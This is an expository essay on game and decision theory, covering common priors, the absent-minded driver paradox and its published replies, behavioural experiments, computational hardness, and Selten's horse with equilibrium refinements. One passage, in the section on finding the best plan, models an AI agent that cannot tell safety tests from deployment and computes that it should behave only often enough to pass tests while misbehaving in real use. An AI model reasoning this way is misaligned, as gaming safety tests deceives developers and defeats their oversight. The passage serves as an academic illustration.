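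Hellman and Pintér (2024), in *Three Variations on Money Pump, Common Prior, and Trade*, say that "posteriors are prior to priors". In their example there are five states, and one player learns only whether the state is among the first three or the last two. If her prior gives each state probability 1/5, her posterior gives 1/3 to each of the first three or 1/2 to each of the last two, depending on what she learns. A prior of 1/6 for each of the first three and 1/4 for each of the last two leads to the same posteriors. Her later behavior is the same under either prior, whether or not her original prior matched the other player's.

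*How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information* (Bonanno and Nehring, 1996) discusses an example of Gul's in which no common prior fits the two people's beliefs. Ana knows whether it is raining. Bo does not, and puts the chance of rain at either 40% or 50%. Whether or not it is raining, Ana thinks Bo's two possible estimates are equally likely. All of this is common knowledge.

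Under a common prior, Ana's beliefs require the two rainy states to have the same probability, x, and the two dry states to have the same probability, y. For Bo to be at 50%, x must equal y, and for him to be at 40%, y must be one and a half times x. These conditions can't both hold, so no common prior fits their beliefs.

Aumann's theorem does not reveal the conflict, because there is no uncertain event for which both people's probabilities are common knowledge. Bonanno and Nehring found a quantity that does. Multiplied by 100, it becomes a ticket with these payments:

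| | Bo puts rain at 40% | Bo puts rain at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | $0 | $22 |
| No rain | $20 | $2 |

Ana knows the row and averages over the columns, so she values the ticket at $11 in every row. Bo knows the column and averages over the rows, so he values it at $12 in every column. This difference is common knowledge. A broker could buy the ticket from Ana for $11.30, sell it to Bo for $11.70, and make 40 cents in every state. Economists call such an opportunity for sure profit a *money pump*.

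Bonanno and Nehring proved that two people have a common prior, in a weak sense, exactly when they have no commonly known difference of this general kind. Stephen Morris and Yossi Feinberg had independently proved a version about bets, and Dov Samet later found a simple geometric proof. A person's possible priors are all the weighted averages of the beliefs she might now hold, and they form a solid shape in the space of probabilities. If Ana's shape and Bo's shape meet, any point in both is a common prior. If they do not meet, a flat surface separates them, and its coefficients give the payments of a bet that both would accept. Samet had earlier studied how to define priors from present beliefs in this way in *Looking Backwards, Looking Inwards* (1996).

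Hellman and Pintér use money pumps to decide what should count as a prior. For one person, a prior must be a weighted average of her possible beliefs, because only these averages protect her from a money pump. For several people, they find three reasonable definitions of a common prior, each matching a different kind of trade and a different kind of money pump, and they leave the choice to the modeller.

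How demanding the assumption is depends on how one measures it. *How common are common priors?* (Hellman and Samet, 2012) examines the same pattern of information as in the four-state bet. Bo can give states 1, 2 and 3 any odds, but a common prior requires him and Ana to agree on the odds of state 1 against state 2. If their beliefs were picked arbitrarily, they would almost never agree exactly. The same is true of Harsanyi's games when each player has at least two possible types.

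Lipman, by contrast, showed that a model with a common prior can reproduce any finite number of layers of belief, provided that the original priors give positive probability to the same states. In his asset example, the owner and the buyer could have had a common prior and private information and still held the same beliefs about each other's beliefs up to the thousandth layer. The two results are compatible because Hellman and Samet keep the set of states fixed and require the common prior to match every layer, while Lipman adds states and lets the very high layers change.

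A practical test cannot ask people about infinitely many layers of belief. The criterion in *Monologues, dialogues, and common priors* (Di Tillio, Lehrer and Samet, 2022) needs only a record of two people repeatedly telling each other their probabilities for an event. Some of these records show that the two people do not share a prior.

### Choosing a prior for someone who never had one

One person's present beliefs are not enough to determine her prior. In the four-state bet, Ana's beliefs determine the odds of state 1 against 2 and of state 3 against 4, but not how likely she was to learn {1, 2} instead of {3, 4}. Bo's beliefs connect the two pairs, because he treats states 1, 2 and 3 as equally likely. Combined with Ana's odds, this means the only common prior gives every state 1/4. Hellman and Samet prove that there is at most one common prior when people's information connects all the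 states in this way and each person gives positive probability to every state she cannot rule out.

The missing weights do not matter if the payoff in each case depends only on the act in that case. For example, the umbrella's owner makes the same choice after a "rain" forecast no matter how often such forecasts come. But when firm 2 publishes a rule for its output, the best rule depends on how likely its costs were to be low, even if the firm has always known them.

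The woman in Counterfactual Mugging faces the same difficulty if she follows UDT, which tells her to choose by the beliefs she held before her observations. Paying is the better policy as long as the prior chance of heads was below about 99%. If the coin is fair, that chance was one half, but she could have reached her present belief that it landed heads from any prior that gave heads some chance. If she had never doubted the result, someone would have to choose a prior for her before she could act on it.

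## The absent-minded driver and Kuhn's theorem

The absent-minded driver plans his trip home in a bar, so he has a real ex ante stage. He knows the whole road, so nobody has to choose a prior for him. But he cannot tell one intersection from the next, which can make him doubt his plan on the way. His best plan leaves the choice partly to chance, and because he is forgetful, it matters whether he tosses one coin in the bar or a new coin at every intersection.

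### Two ways to randomize

A player uses a *mixed strategy* if she randomizes once, at the start, over whole strategies, each of which is a complete set of instructions for the game. She uses a *behavioral strategy* if she randomizes separately at each information set. Behavioral strategies are much easier to write down. A player with ten information sets and two actions at each has 1,024 complete sets of instructions, so a mixed strategy is a list of 1,024 probabilities, while a behavioral strategy needs only ten, one for each information set.

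In 1953 the mathematician Harold Kuhn proved that a player with perfect recall can replace any mixed strategy with a behavioral strategy that leads to each point in the game tree with the same probability, whatever the other players do. Foo and Schipper (2026), in *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness*, point out that Kuhn also proved the converse, which most textbooks omit: if every mixed strategy has a behavioral equivalent, the player has perfect recall.

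The construction, as set out in the lecture notes *Games in Extensive Form*, uses conditional probabilities. Let m(s) be the probability that the mixed strategy gives to the complete strategy s. At an information set h, ignore every strategy that could not lead there. The probability of action a at h is then

σ(a | h) = [ Σ m(s) over strategies that could lead to h and choose a there ] / [ Σ m(s) over strategies that could lead to h ]

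If the denominator is zero, the player never gets to h, and any choice there will do.

Suppose Ana decides whether to go out and, if she does, whether to take the bus or a taxi. Her mixed strategy gives probability 0.3 to "out, bus", 0.1 to "out, taxi", 0.2 to "in, but bus if out" and 0.4 to "in, but taxi if out". She goes out only under the first two strategies, so she goes out with probability 0.4 and, once out, takes the bus with probability 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. Her overall chance of taking the bus is 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3, as it was under the mixed strategy. Averaging over all four strategies would wrongly give 0.5 as the probability that she takes the bus once she is out.

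The numbers match because the fractions cancel along any path. The numerator at one information set is the denominator at the next, since a strategy could lead to the next set exactly when it could lead to this one and chooses the action on the path. This step needs perfect recall. If Ana forgot what she had done, strategies with different pasts would lead to the same information set, and the fraction would combine them.

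For example, suppose a player goes left or right, forgets which, and then goes left or right again. Her mixed strategy is "left, left" half the time and "right, right" the other half, so her two moves always match. No behavioral strategy can produce this pattern. If she tosses a fair coin at each move, the moves differ half the time, and they always match only if she picks one side for certain. The mixed strategy works even though she forgets her first move, because a single toss at the start decides both moves.

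The reverse failure occurs when she cannot tell the second move from the first. Both moves belong to one information set, so a complete strategy must give the same instruction for both. A mixed strategy can therefore produce "left, left" or "right, right" but never "left, right". With a behavioral strategy she tosses again at each move, so a fair coin gives "left, right" a quarter of the time. Piccione and Rubinstein call this *absentmindedness*, meaning that a single path through the tree passes through the same information set twice.

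Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, follow the game theorist Klaus Ritzberger in breaking perfect recall into three independent requirements. A player must remember what she did, remember what she knew, and be able to tell past from future. The player whose moves must match forgets what she did. The woman who bets her 2 on a coin forgets something she knew, which is how the coin fell. An absentminded player cannot tell whether she has already made a decision or has yet to make it.

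A lone decision maker can gain from randomizing only if they are absentminded. A mixed strategy's expected payoff is an average of the payoffs of pure strategies, so it cannot exceed the best of them. A behavioral strategy cannot beat the best pure strategy either, unless the decision maker is absentminded, a result that Piccione and Rubinstein credit to John Isbell (1957).

### The plan made in the bar

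Piccione and Rubinstein's driver has to leave the highway at the second intersection to get home, which is worth 4. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, which is worth 0. If he passes both, he spends the night in a motel, which is worth 1. The intersections look the same to him, and he will not remember having passed the first when he reaches the second.

If he does not randomize, he can only plan to exit at every intersection, which is worth 0, or at none, which is worth 1. So he plans to continue. When he comes to an intersection, he thinks it equally likely to be the first or the second, because his plan takes him through both. Exiting now appears to be worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2, more than the 1 he gets by continuing to the motel. He has learned nothing new, since he knew in the bar that he would come to an intersection, and his preferences have not changed. But if he concludes that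 he should exit, he must also conclude that he would have exited at the first intersection, so this must be the first, and he should continue.

Randomizing raises his payoff but does not end the difficulty. If he continues with probability p at each intersection, he gets home with probability p(1 − p) and ends up in the motel with probability p². His expected payoff is

U(p) = p² + 4p(1 − p) = 4p − 3p²

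A fair coin gives an expected payoff of 1.25. The slope of U is 4 − 6p, so the best plan is p = 2/3, which gives 4/3.

Suppose he follows this plan and comes to an intersection. Over many trips, he would come to the second intersection two-thirds as often as the first, so he puts the chance that this is the first at 1/(1 + 2/3) = 0.6. He now considers a new p for this intersection and any later one:

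0.6 · [p² + 4p(1 − p)] + 0.4 · [p + 4(1 − p)] = 1.6 + 1.2p − 1.8p²

This is largest at p = 1/3, where it is 1.8, compared with 1.6 if he keeps to 2/3. He therefore wants to exit twice as often as he planned. Yet using 1/3 from the start would have been worth only 1.

The calculation combines a new rule with beliefs that came from the old one. The 0.4 chance that he has already passed an intersection assumes that he continued there with probability 2/3. But if this is the second intersection, he presumably reasoned the same way at the first and switched to 1/3 there. Piccione and Rubinstein looked for a rule that the driver would not want to change when his beliefs come from that same rule. The only one is to continue with probability 4/9, which is worth about 1.19, so the only time-consistent plan is not the best one. They trace the problem to a standard assumption of decision theory, that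 the state of the world does not depend on what the person does. The assumption fails here because the driver can be at the second intersection only if he continued at the first.

### Choosing at one intersection only

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, replied that the analysis was questionable and that there was "no paradox or inconsistency". They argued that a driver at one intersection can choose his action only at that intersection, and knows that he will reason, or has already reasoned, the same way at the other. He should therefore take his behavior at the other intersection as given when he chooses, and then check that his choice matches it.

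Let q be the probability that he continues at the other intersection. He is at the first with probability 1/(1 + q) and at the second with probability q/(1 + q). If this is the first, exiting gives 0, while continuing gives q · 1 + (1 − q) · 4 = 4 − 3q. If it is the second, continuing gives 1 instead of 4, a loss of 3. His expected gain from continuing is therefore

[(4 − 3q) − 3q] / (1 + q) = (4 − 6q) / (1 + q)

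If q is below 2/3, he wants to continue for certain, and if it is above 2/3, he wants to exit for certain. Neither choice matches what he assumed about the other intersection. At q = 2/3, he expects 1.6 whether he exits or continues, so he is content to follow the weighted coin. The plan he made at the bar is therefore the only one that passes the test.

Economists call a strategy *planning-optimal* if it is best at the outset and *action-optimal* if it passes this test. The numerator, 4 − 6q, is also the slope of U because both are the sum of the same two effects. The planning payoff depends on p once for each intersection, so its slope is the effect of continuing slightly more often at the first intersection plus the effect of doing so at the second. The driver adds up these two effects when he does not know which intersection he is at. At the best plan, no small change can raise the payoff,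 so a change at a single visit cannot be worth making either. Piccione and Rubinstein proved in their original paper that every planning-optimal strategy is action-optimal in this sense.

In *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver*, Board found that the result can fail when forgetting makes information sets overlap. For example, the driver might recognize the first intersection but be unsure at the second which one he is at.

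The converse is false even for ordinary absentmindedness, because a flat slope does not guarantee a maximum. Suppose the first exit is worth 1, the second 0 and the motel 2. The planning payoff is 1 − p + 2p², and the best plan, always continuing, yields 2. A driver who always exits gets only 1 but still passes the test. He is sure that he is at the first intersection, and he expects that if he continued, he would take the second exit, for 0. The plan p = 1/4 passes too, because it leaves him indifferent at each intersection, yet its payoff of 0.875 is the lowest of any plan.

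If several strategies are stable, Aumann and colleagues use the planning stage to choose among them. The driver can coordinate his two choices only before he sets out, so he should pick the best stable strategy while he is still in the bar. After that, he has no reason to depart from it.

### Two questions that divide the replies

*Games and Economic Behavior* published the absent-minded driver problem in a 1997 symposium, with replies from Aumann and colleagues, Battigalli, Gilboa, Lipman and the computer scientist Joseph Halpern. Piccione and Rubinstein's closing paper, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), sorted the replies by whether they include a planning stage before the trip and whether they let the driver, at one intersection, control what he will do at a later one.

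| | Planning stage? | What he controls at an intersection | Stable chance of continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piccione and Rubinstein's calculation | Yes | This choice and later ones | 4/9 |
| Aumann and colleagues | Yes | This choice only | 2/3 |
| Battigalli | Yes | This choice, and later information sets that his plan would never reach | 2/3 |
| Halpern | Yes | This choice and later ones, but he reconsiders only at the first intersection | 2/3 |
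| Gilboa | No | This choice only | 2/3 |

Battigalli's rule suits a team whose members cannot talk to each other. For example, an officer in the field cannot tell the artillery to depart from the plan if the artillery will see nothing unusual. Piccione and Rubinstein accept this for some teams, but note that people who cannot pass on information can sometimes pass on orders. The officer may be unable to describe the enemy's position but able to signal "fire".

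Halpern's driver avoids the problem by assuming, whenever he reconsiders, that he is at the first intersection. One defense is that he would change his plan at the first opportunity, so wanting to change it is a sign that he is at the first intersection. Piccione and Rubinstein object that he should then also learn something from *not* wanting to change it.

Gilboa replaces the driver with two agents who have the same payoffs and are equally likely to move first. This resembles the agent form of a game, which assigns a separate agent to each information set, but here two agents share one set. Besides the solution at 2/3, his game has an equilibrium in which one agent always exits and the other always continues. It pays 0 or 4 with equal probability, an average of 2. A real absentminded driver could not achieve this average, because he cannot assign different roles to his two selves.

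Piccione and Rubinstein disagree with Aumann and colleagues. They argue that a driver who changes his mind here has evidence that he will do the same in identical circumstances later, and ask what "mysterious psychic process" would make him regard the change as a single event. They also imagine a computer program that tells the driver what to do at each intersection. After it gives its answer, he can accept it or replace the program with one that uses some other fixed probability from then on. If the program's answer is 2/3 and the alternative is 1/3, his expected payoff is 1.6 if he accepts and 1.8 if he replaces the program, so he should replace it. This problem would never arise with a program that uses 4/9, though they concede that such a program would fail other tests.

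So the answer seems to depend on what the driver can do at an intersection. If he can adopt a new rule that will bind him later, he has an option that he lacks in Aumann and colleagues' model. If he can only choose whether to turn now, their analysis looks right, because that choice does not affect what he would do at the other intersection. Piccione and Rubinstein call commitment to the best plan "obviously the normative rule of behavior", and doubt only that expected-utility reasoning at the intersection supports it.

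An agent that follows updateless decision theory does not need that support. It would follow the policy that is best from the standpoint of the bar, which is to continue with probability 2/3. The example reached the theory's proponents through a LessWrong post, also called *The Absent-Minded Driver*.

### Counting trips or counting intersections

The belief of 0.6 comes from counting visits to intersections. One could instead count trips and divide each trip's probability equally among the intersections it reaches. With p = 2/3, a third of trips end at the first exit and two-thirds reach both intersections, so the chance of being at the first is 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3. With this belief, the driver would expect 5/3 from continuing and 4/3 from exiting, so the best plan would fail Aumann and colleagues' test as well.

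Piccione and Rubinstein had no firm view about which belief is right, but they found that counting trips can lead someone to accept a bet that loses money on average. Suppose a coin toss sends a traveler down a road with either one stop or two, and all the stops look alike. At every stop, someone offers her a bet that pays $1.10 if she is on the one-stop road and costs $1 if she is not. If she counts trips, she puts the chance of each road at one half and accepts. But she accepts twice on the two-stop road, so she wins $1.10 half the time and loses $2 the other half. If she counted stops, she would put the chance of the one-stop road at one third and refuse.

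Counting visits also has an odd result. The driver values his plan at 4/3 in the bar but at 1.6 at an intersection. Grove and Halpern observed in the symposium that he would therefore consider 4/3 a fair price for giving up the trip while still in the bar, but would refuse it at the first intersection, even though he always knew he would get there.

Aumann, Hart and Perry's companion note, *The Forgetful Passenger*, makes this less strange with an example in which the traveler has no choice of route. Half of all journeys end at A after one stop. The others go on to a second stop and then end at B or C with equal chance. At each stop, the passenger can pay $30 for a ticket that pays $100 if he ends up at C. At the start, a single ticket is a bad buy, because the chance of C is only a quarter. At the second stop it is a good buy, because the chance is a half. If he buys whenever he is asked,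 his expected profit is

½ × (−$30) + ¼ × (−$60) + ¼ × ($200 − $60) = $5

He is right to refuse one ticket at the start and to accept at every stop, because the second is a different gamble, with more tickets on the journeys that may win. The driver's valuation is higher for a similar reason, since trips that get past the first exit have better prospects and are counted twice.

### What people do at the intersection

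In *Imperfect recall and time inconsistencies*, Levati, Uhl and Zultan (2013) tested whether people depart from their own plans. They gave 144 students in Jena a series of colored road maps with different payoffs. For each map, a student filled an imaginary urn with 100 balls marked "exit" or "continue", and the computer drew a ball at each intersection. In the planning stage, the student filled one urn for the whole trip. In the action stage, each map came up twice among 144 decisions, and the student filled a new urn each time. With so many similar maps, students could rarely tell whether they had seen one before.

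For half of the students, the first appearance of a map counted as the first intersection. For the others, the computer randomly assigned the two decisions to the intersections, so even a perfect memory would not have helped. Half of each group also guessed which intersection they were at and bet on the guess.

In each of the ten payoff patterns with the driver's conflict, and in all four versions of the experiment, students continued less often in the action stage than they had planned. On average, their probability of continuing was 69.0% of the planned probability when they relied on memory and 85.1% when the computer assigned the intersections. One pattern used the driver's payoffs multiplied by ten. With those payoffs, the best plan is to continue 67% of the time, but a driver who re-chooses for both intersections would continue 33% of the time.

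| Average chance of continuing, driver's payoffs | Planned | At the intersection |
|---|---|---|
| Memory, with guesses | 78% | 44% |
| Memory, no guesses | 77% | 53% |
| Random assignment, with guesses | 74% | 69% |
| Random assignment, no guesses | 80% | 76% |

The larger drop among students who relied on memory is partly sensible. A map shown late in the session is more likely to be a repeat, so it makes sense to exit more often as the session goes on, and these students did. The random assignment removes this reason, and the remaining drop is much smaller.

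Even there, these payoffs do not separate the two theories well. The students planned to continue more than 67% of the time, and by Aumann and colleagues' own test, someone who expects to continue too often at the other intersection should exit more at this one. A map with exits worth 20 and 50 and a motel worth 30 provides better evidence. The best plan is to continue 75% of the time, but students in the random-assignment groups planned to continue only 61% and 64% of the time. Given those plans, they should have continued more often at the intersection, but they continued less often, 56% and 58% of the time.

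The students were probably not doing Piccione and Rubinstein's calculation. In the random-assignment group, a guess about which intersection they were at was no better than a coin toss. Yet with the driver's payoffs, students continued 75% of the time when they guessed "first" and 59% when they guessed "second". On another map, the first exit was worth 50, the second 10 and the motel 30, so the best policy was always to exit. Students planned to continue 2% of the time but did so 23% of the time in the action stage, perhaps because continuing is better for someone already at the second intersection. Levati and colleagues suggest that people sometimes act as if they knew where they were.

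### Finding the best plan is hard

The driver's problem can be solved with one line of calculus. In a problem with many information sets and repeated visits, the expected payoff is still a polynomial in the probabilities that make up a behavioral strategy, but it may have thousands of variables. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* that, conversely, any polynomial in such probabilities is the expected payoff of some decision problem with imperfect recall. Finding the best plan is therefore as hard as maximizing polynomials in general, which is *NP-hard*, meaning that no known method is fast on all large cases.

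Stable strategies are easier to find. In any such problem, the gain from a single departure at an information set is the slope of the polynomial in that direction, weighted by how often the player reaches the set. A strategy that passes Aumann and colleagues' test is thus a *first-order optimum*, a point where the polynomial does not slope upward in any available direction. Tewolde and colleagues call it a CDT equilibrium, after causal decision theory, which judges an act by its effects. A computer can approach one by moving uphill in small steps.

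One of their examples concerns an AI agent that cannot tell a safety test from real use and does not remember earlier tests. In real use, it gets 10 for misbehaving and 1 for behaving. The developer tests it with probability 4/5 and, if it passes, tests it once more with the same probability. Misbehaving in a test ends everything, for 0. If the agent behaves with probability p each time, its expected payoff is

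(10 − 9p) · (0.2 + 0.16p + 0.64p²)

The best plan is to behave about 55% of the time, which is worth about 2.43. Always misbehaving is worth only 2, but an agent that considers one choice at a time would not depart from it. Behaving just once would lose 9 if this were real use, which has a probability of 0.2, so the expected loss is 1.8. Behaving would help in a test only if real use came next, so the expected gain is 0.8 × 0.2 × 10 = 1.6, which is less than the loss.

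Tewolde and colleagues compared several algorithms on 61 problems. Some were of this kind, some involved searching for people in a network while forgetting the records of anyone unsuitable, and some were random trees. The largest had over 20 million points. Gurobi, a commercial program, guarantees the true optimum if it finishes, but it finished on only 28% of the problems. Ordinary uphill steps found a stable strategy on 72%, and a form of *regret matching* found one on 90%. Regret matching gives each action a probability in proportion to how much better it would have done so far than the strategy in use.

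In the smaller problems for which they report a known optimum, the faster methods found it too. But in one problem they constructed, both kinds of method settle on a strategy that is arbitrarily worse than the best one.

### A bargainer who loses track of time

Forgetting prevents the driver from being sure of getting home, but it can help a player who is dealing with someone else. *Bargaining with Absentmindedness* (Wittbrodt 2026) models two people who must agree on one of two deals before a deadline. In each round, the proposer offers one of the deals, and the respondent accepts or refuses. If they never agree, both get nothing. A respondent who knows that it is the last round will accept anything, so the proposer offers her favorite deal and he takes it at once.

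Suppose instead that the respondent cannot tell which round it is. There are two rounds, and delay does not reduce the payoffs. The proposer's favorite deal gives her 4 and him 1, while his favorite gives her 2 and him 3. In one equilibrium, he accepts her favorite half the time in either round. She always offers it in the first round. In the last round, she offers it two-thirds of the time and otherwise offers his favorite. He is willing to refuse her favorite because there may be another round with a better offer. She is willing to offer his favorite in the last round because he would refuse hers half the time, so offering either deal gives her an expected payoff of 2.

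He expects about 1.17 instead of 1, and she expects 3 instead of 4. They fail to agree a sixth of the time. His poor sense of time makes delay possible but not certain, because there are also equilibria without delay. In one, he always accepts her favorite, and in another, she offers his at once.

Wittbrodt proves that the respondent's action-stage equilibria are the same as those in which he chooses one acceptance rule at the outset and applies it in every round. He therefore need not be forgetful. A union's bargaining committee, for example, may know the date but have a mandate that does not change as the deadline approaches. The advantage is fragile, however. In a two-round version where the proposer can offer any division of a fixed sum, delay occurs only if waiting costs nothing, because otherwise she can avoid the wait by making a slightly better offer early.

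Schlegel and Sun consider people who can choose to forget. A buyer wants to inspect information before paying for it, but once he has seen it he no longer needs to pay. If he could commit to forgetting it unless he bought it, the seller could safely let him inspect it. They suggest that software running in a sealed part of a computer could make this commitment believable by deleting what it has read if there is no sale.

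## Selten's horse: one player or many agents

Gilboa turned the absent-minded driver into two agents with the same payoffs. The economist Reinhard Selten had split players up in a similar way two decades earlier, although his players forget nothing. He was concerned with the exception in the umbrella proof, a bad instruction for a situation that never arises, because in a game the other players may be relying on that instruction. Selten concluded that game theorists have to examine each decision point separately and that a table of whole strategies leaves out something they need, though others have argued that the table is enough.

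### The horse

*Reexamination of the perfectness concept for equilibrium points in extensive games* (Selten 1974; journal version 1975) illustrates the problem with a three-player game now known as Selten's horse. Ana moves first and passes the move to either Bo or Cleo. If Bo gets it, he can stop the game, which gives each player a payoff of 1, or pass the move to Cleo. Cleo chooses red or blue without knowing who passed her the move. The payoffs below are in the order Ana, Bo, Cleo.

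| | Cleo would choose red | Cleo would choose blue |
|---|---|---|
| Ana passes to Cleo | 3, 2, 2 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Ana passes to Bo, who passes to Cleo | 4, 4, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Ana passes to Bo, who stops | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

In one Nash equilibrium, Ana passes to Cleo, Cleo chooses red, and Bo would stop if he got to move. Ana gets 3 and would get only 1 by passing to Bo. Cleo gets 2 and would get 0 by choosing blue. Bo never moves, so changing his plan can't raise his payoff.

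But if Bo did get the move, he could expect 4 by passing it on, since Cleo is going to choose red, and only 1 by stopping. If Ana realized this, she would pass to Bo to get 4 herself. Cleo would then get nothing from red and would switch to blue. The equilibrium therefore requires that Bo would stop at least a third of the time if he got the move, even though nobody expects him to get it.

In the other kind of equilibrium, Ana passes to Bo, Bo stops, and Cleo would choose red no more than a quarter of the time. Each player gets 1, which is less than in the first equilibrium.

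Selten's earlier remedy for empty threats required the strategies to be mutual best responses in every *subgame*, a part of the tree that can be played as a game of its own. That requirement does not help here, because Cleo cannot tell Bo's pass from Ana's, so the part of the tree that starts with Bo's move is not a separate game. Selten had called equilibria that met the requirement "perfect", but he now described that choice of word as "premature" and renamed them "subgame perfect".

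### Trembling hands

The new requirement assumes people make mistakes. In a *perturbed game*, every action at every information set has at least some small probability, as if the player's hand sometimes trembled. An equilibrium is *trembling-hand perfect* if it is the limit of equilibria of perturbed games as the probability of mistakes approaches zero. Selten proved that every finite game with perfect recall has at least one such equilibrium.

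Suppose that each player in the horse makes a mistake once in a thousand moves. Even if Ana means to pass to Cleo, Bo now sometimes gets the move, so his choice affects his payoff. Passing to Cleo is worth 0.999 × 4, or about 4, to Bo, so he does this unless he makes a mistake. Ana can then expect about 3.99 from passing to Bo and about 3.00 from passing to Cleo, so she switches to Bo. Making the mistakes rarer does not restore the first equilibrium.

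The second equilibrium survives. In it, Cleo moves only if Ana or Bo makes a mistake. Red gives her 2 if the mistake was Ana's, and blue gives her 1 if it was Bo's, so she prefers blue when Bo's mistakes are more than about twice as likely as Ana's. The definition requires only that *some* pattern of vanishing mistakes support the equilibrium, and a pattern with those relative likelihoods does.

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Sequential Equilibria*, use beliefs instead of mistakes to test whether a plan is optimal. In a *sequential equilibrium*, each player has beliefs at every information set about how play reached it, even if the strategies never lead there. Given those beliefs, every decision must be part of an optimal strategy for the rest of the game. The beliefs must be a limit of those that Bayes' rule would give as the probabilities of mistakes shrink to zero. Bo's plan to stop fails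 this test because he would expect Cleo to choose red. Cleo's plan to choose blue passes if she would think it at least two-thirds likely that Bo's choice had led to her turn.

Neugebauer, Sadrieh and Selten (2025) tested the theory in *Taming Selten's horse with impulse response*. They had people set how often they would take each action in 100 automated plays. People repeated this for 50 rounds, or for as many as they could finish in two hours. The numbers below are the shares of plays that ended in each equilibrium's outcome.

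| | Ana passes to Cleo, who chooses red | Ana passes to Bo, who stops |
|---|---|---|
| Changing groups, 50 rounds | 37% | 17% |
| Changing groups, two hours | 41% | 16% |
| Fixed groups, two hours | 73% | 10% |

These results count against trembling-hand perfection as a prediction, but less clearly against Selten's objection to the first equilibrium. The most common choice in Bo's role was to pass the move on every time, as Selten said a sensible Bo would. Most choices in that role were to stop less than a third of the time, which is too rarely to support the first equilibrium. In the changing groups, people in Ana's role passed to Bo about half the time. At that rate, if Bo always passes the move on and Cleo always chooses red, Ana, Bo and Cleo average 3.5, 3 and 1. Ana could get 4 by always passing to Bo, but only until Cleo noticed and switched to blue.

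Sadanand and Tsakas (2023), in *Selten's Horse*, also found that people strongly avoided the perfect equilibrium, though their experiment accidentally gave Bo 3 instead of 2 in the first equilibrium. They too doubt the objection, arguing that Bo's plan to stop need not be optimal because it is not a threat against anyone.

### A player as a team of agents

The agent form, which Selten called the *agent normal form*, has a separate agent for each of a player's information sets. These agents share the player's payoffs but make their mistakes independently. In the horse, no player has more than one information set, so the agent form is the same as the ordinary table. The two can differ when a player has several information sets.

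The posterior-lottery model that Selten suggested to Harsanyi splits a player by type instead. Harsanyi noted that it can be set up even if the players' beliefs do not come from a common prior. This kind of splitting is fairly harmless, since only one of a player's types plays and the other types' mistakes cannot affect it. In the agent form, one agent's outcome may depend on what another agent of the same player does later.

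Consider a single player who can take 1 now or move on to a choice between 1 and 0. In the agent form, she should take 1 now, because her later self might slip and choose 0, which makes moving on worth slightly less than 1, however rare such slips are. In the normal form, "take 1 now" and "move on, then take 1" are both worth exactly 1, so she may choose either.

*Perfect Quasi-Perfect Equilibrium* (Blume and Meier 2019) takes this example from the game theorist Eric van Damme. In his *quasi-perfect equilibrium*, players allow for other people's mistakes but not their own, so the concept permits her to move on. Blume and Meier find this odd, because she risks a mistake for no possible gain.

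They also give an example in which worrying about one's own mistakes looks foolish. Ana can choose between 1 and 0 for both herself and Bo, or let Bo make the same choice for them. If she thinks she will slip twice in a thousand times and Bo only once, then under the agent form she should let Bo choose. Yet handing over the choice is *weakly dominated*, meaning that keeping it and taking 1 is never worse, and is better if Bo gets it wrong. Blume and Meier propose that players should treat their own future mistakes as possible but infinitely less likely than everyone else's combined. The lone player then takes 1 now, and Ana keeps the choice.

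These disagreements depend on exact ties. If taking the money now paid 0.99, the lone player should move on whenever her chance of slipping was below 1%. Pimienta and Shen, in *On the Equivalence Between (Quasi-)Perfect and Sequential Equilibrium*, complete a proof that perfect, quasi-perfect and sequential equilibria are the same for almost all payoffs.

Forgetting can create a much larger gap. A player chooses A or B, forgets which, and then chooses A or B again. She earns 2 for choosing B both times, 1 for choosing A both times and nothing otherwise. The best policy is to choose B both times, and an agent that follows updateless decision theory would adopt it.

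If her two choices are treated as made by separate agents, choosing A both times is stable. When the first agent expects the second to choose A, A gives 1 and B gives 0. The second agent, believing that the first chose A, faces the same payoffs. The plan remains stable when the agents make occasional mistakes, because a small chance of 2 is worth less than a nearly certain 1. Piccione and Rubinstein use a problem of this form to show that dividing a forgetful player into selves can leave her with an inferior plan. The agent form can therefore be too lenient, since it accepts a plan here that is worth half as much as the best one. It can also be too strict, since in the first example it rejects a plan that is as good as any other.

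If she could remember her first choice, A-A would fail. After choosing B she would choose B again, getting 2 instead of 0, and knowing this she would start with B. Piccione and Rubinstein call the general rule the "no single improvement" property. With perfect recall, a plan is optimal if no change to the action at a single information set, including those the plan never reaches, would improve it from there on. A-A fails this test because it prescribes A after B.

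### Is the table enough?

Selten called the normal form "an inadequate representation" of a game tree because it does not show which equilibria are subgame perfect. In 1986 the game theorists Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens argued that, on the contrary, it was enough to study the *reduced normal form*, a table that merges a player's strategies if they give everyone the same payoffs whatever the other players do.

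Their reason was that fully rational players can work out complete strategies before the game and then carry them out. Redrawing the tree should therefore not change what they do, as long as the available strategies and payoffs stay the same. For the lone player, "take 1 now" and "move on, then take 1" merge into a single strategy worth 1, so she no longer has to decide when to take the money, and her only alternative is worth 0.

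Kohlberg and Mertens looked for *stable* sets of equilibria, which must withstand every pattern of small mistakes, not just one. They listed the requirements for a good definition of stability, but none of their own definitions met them all. Hillas (1990), in *On the Definition of the Strategic Stability of Equilibria*, later found one that did.

The objection from sequential rationality is that a player acts at a particular point, with beliefs about how she got there, and merging strategies can remove that point from the description of the game. Mailath, Swinkels and Samuelson (1993) observe in *Extensive Form Reasoning in Normal Form Games* that trees with the same reduced normal form can have different information sets and subgames. Kohlberg and Mertens themselves gave an example in which a stable set contains no sequential equilibrium.

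However, some solutions of the table work in every tree. In a *proper equilibrium*, players are far less likely to make a mistake that lowers their payoff a lot than one that lowers it a little. According to *Sufficient conditions for stable equilibria* (2006), a proper equilibrium of the full table yields a sequential equilibrium in every tree that has that table.

Mailath and colleagues found that the table also contains much of the structure that seemed to require a tree. They rely on a property called *strategic independence*. In the café-or-park game, suppose Bo can see where Ana went. For any two of his four strategies, he has one that matches the first if Ana goes to the café and the second if she goes to the park. The table therefore shows that he can decide separately what to do in each case. If he cannot see her, he has no strategy that matches "always the café" when she goes to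 the café and "always the park" when she goes to the park.

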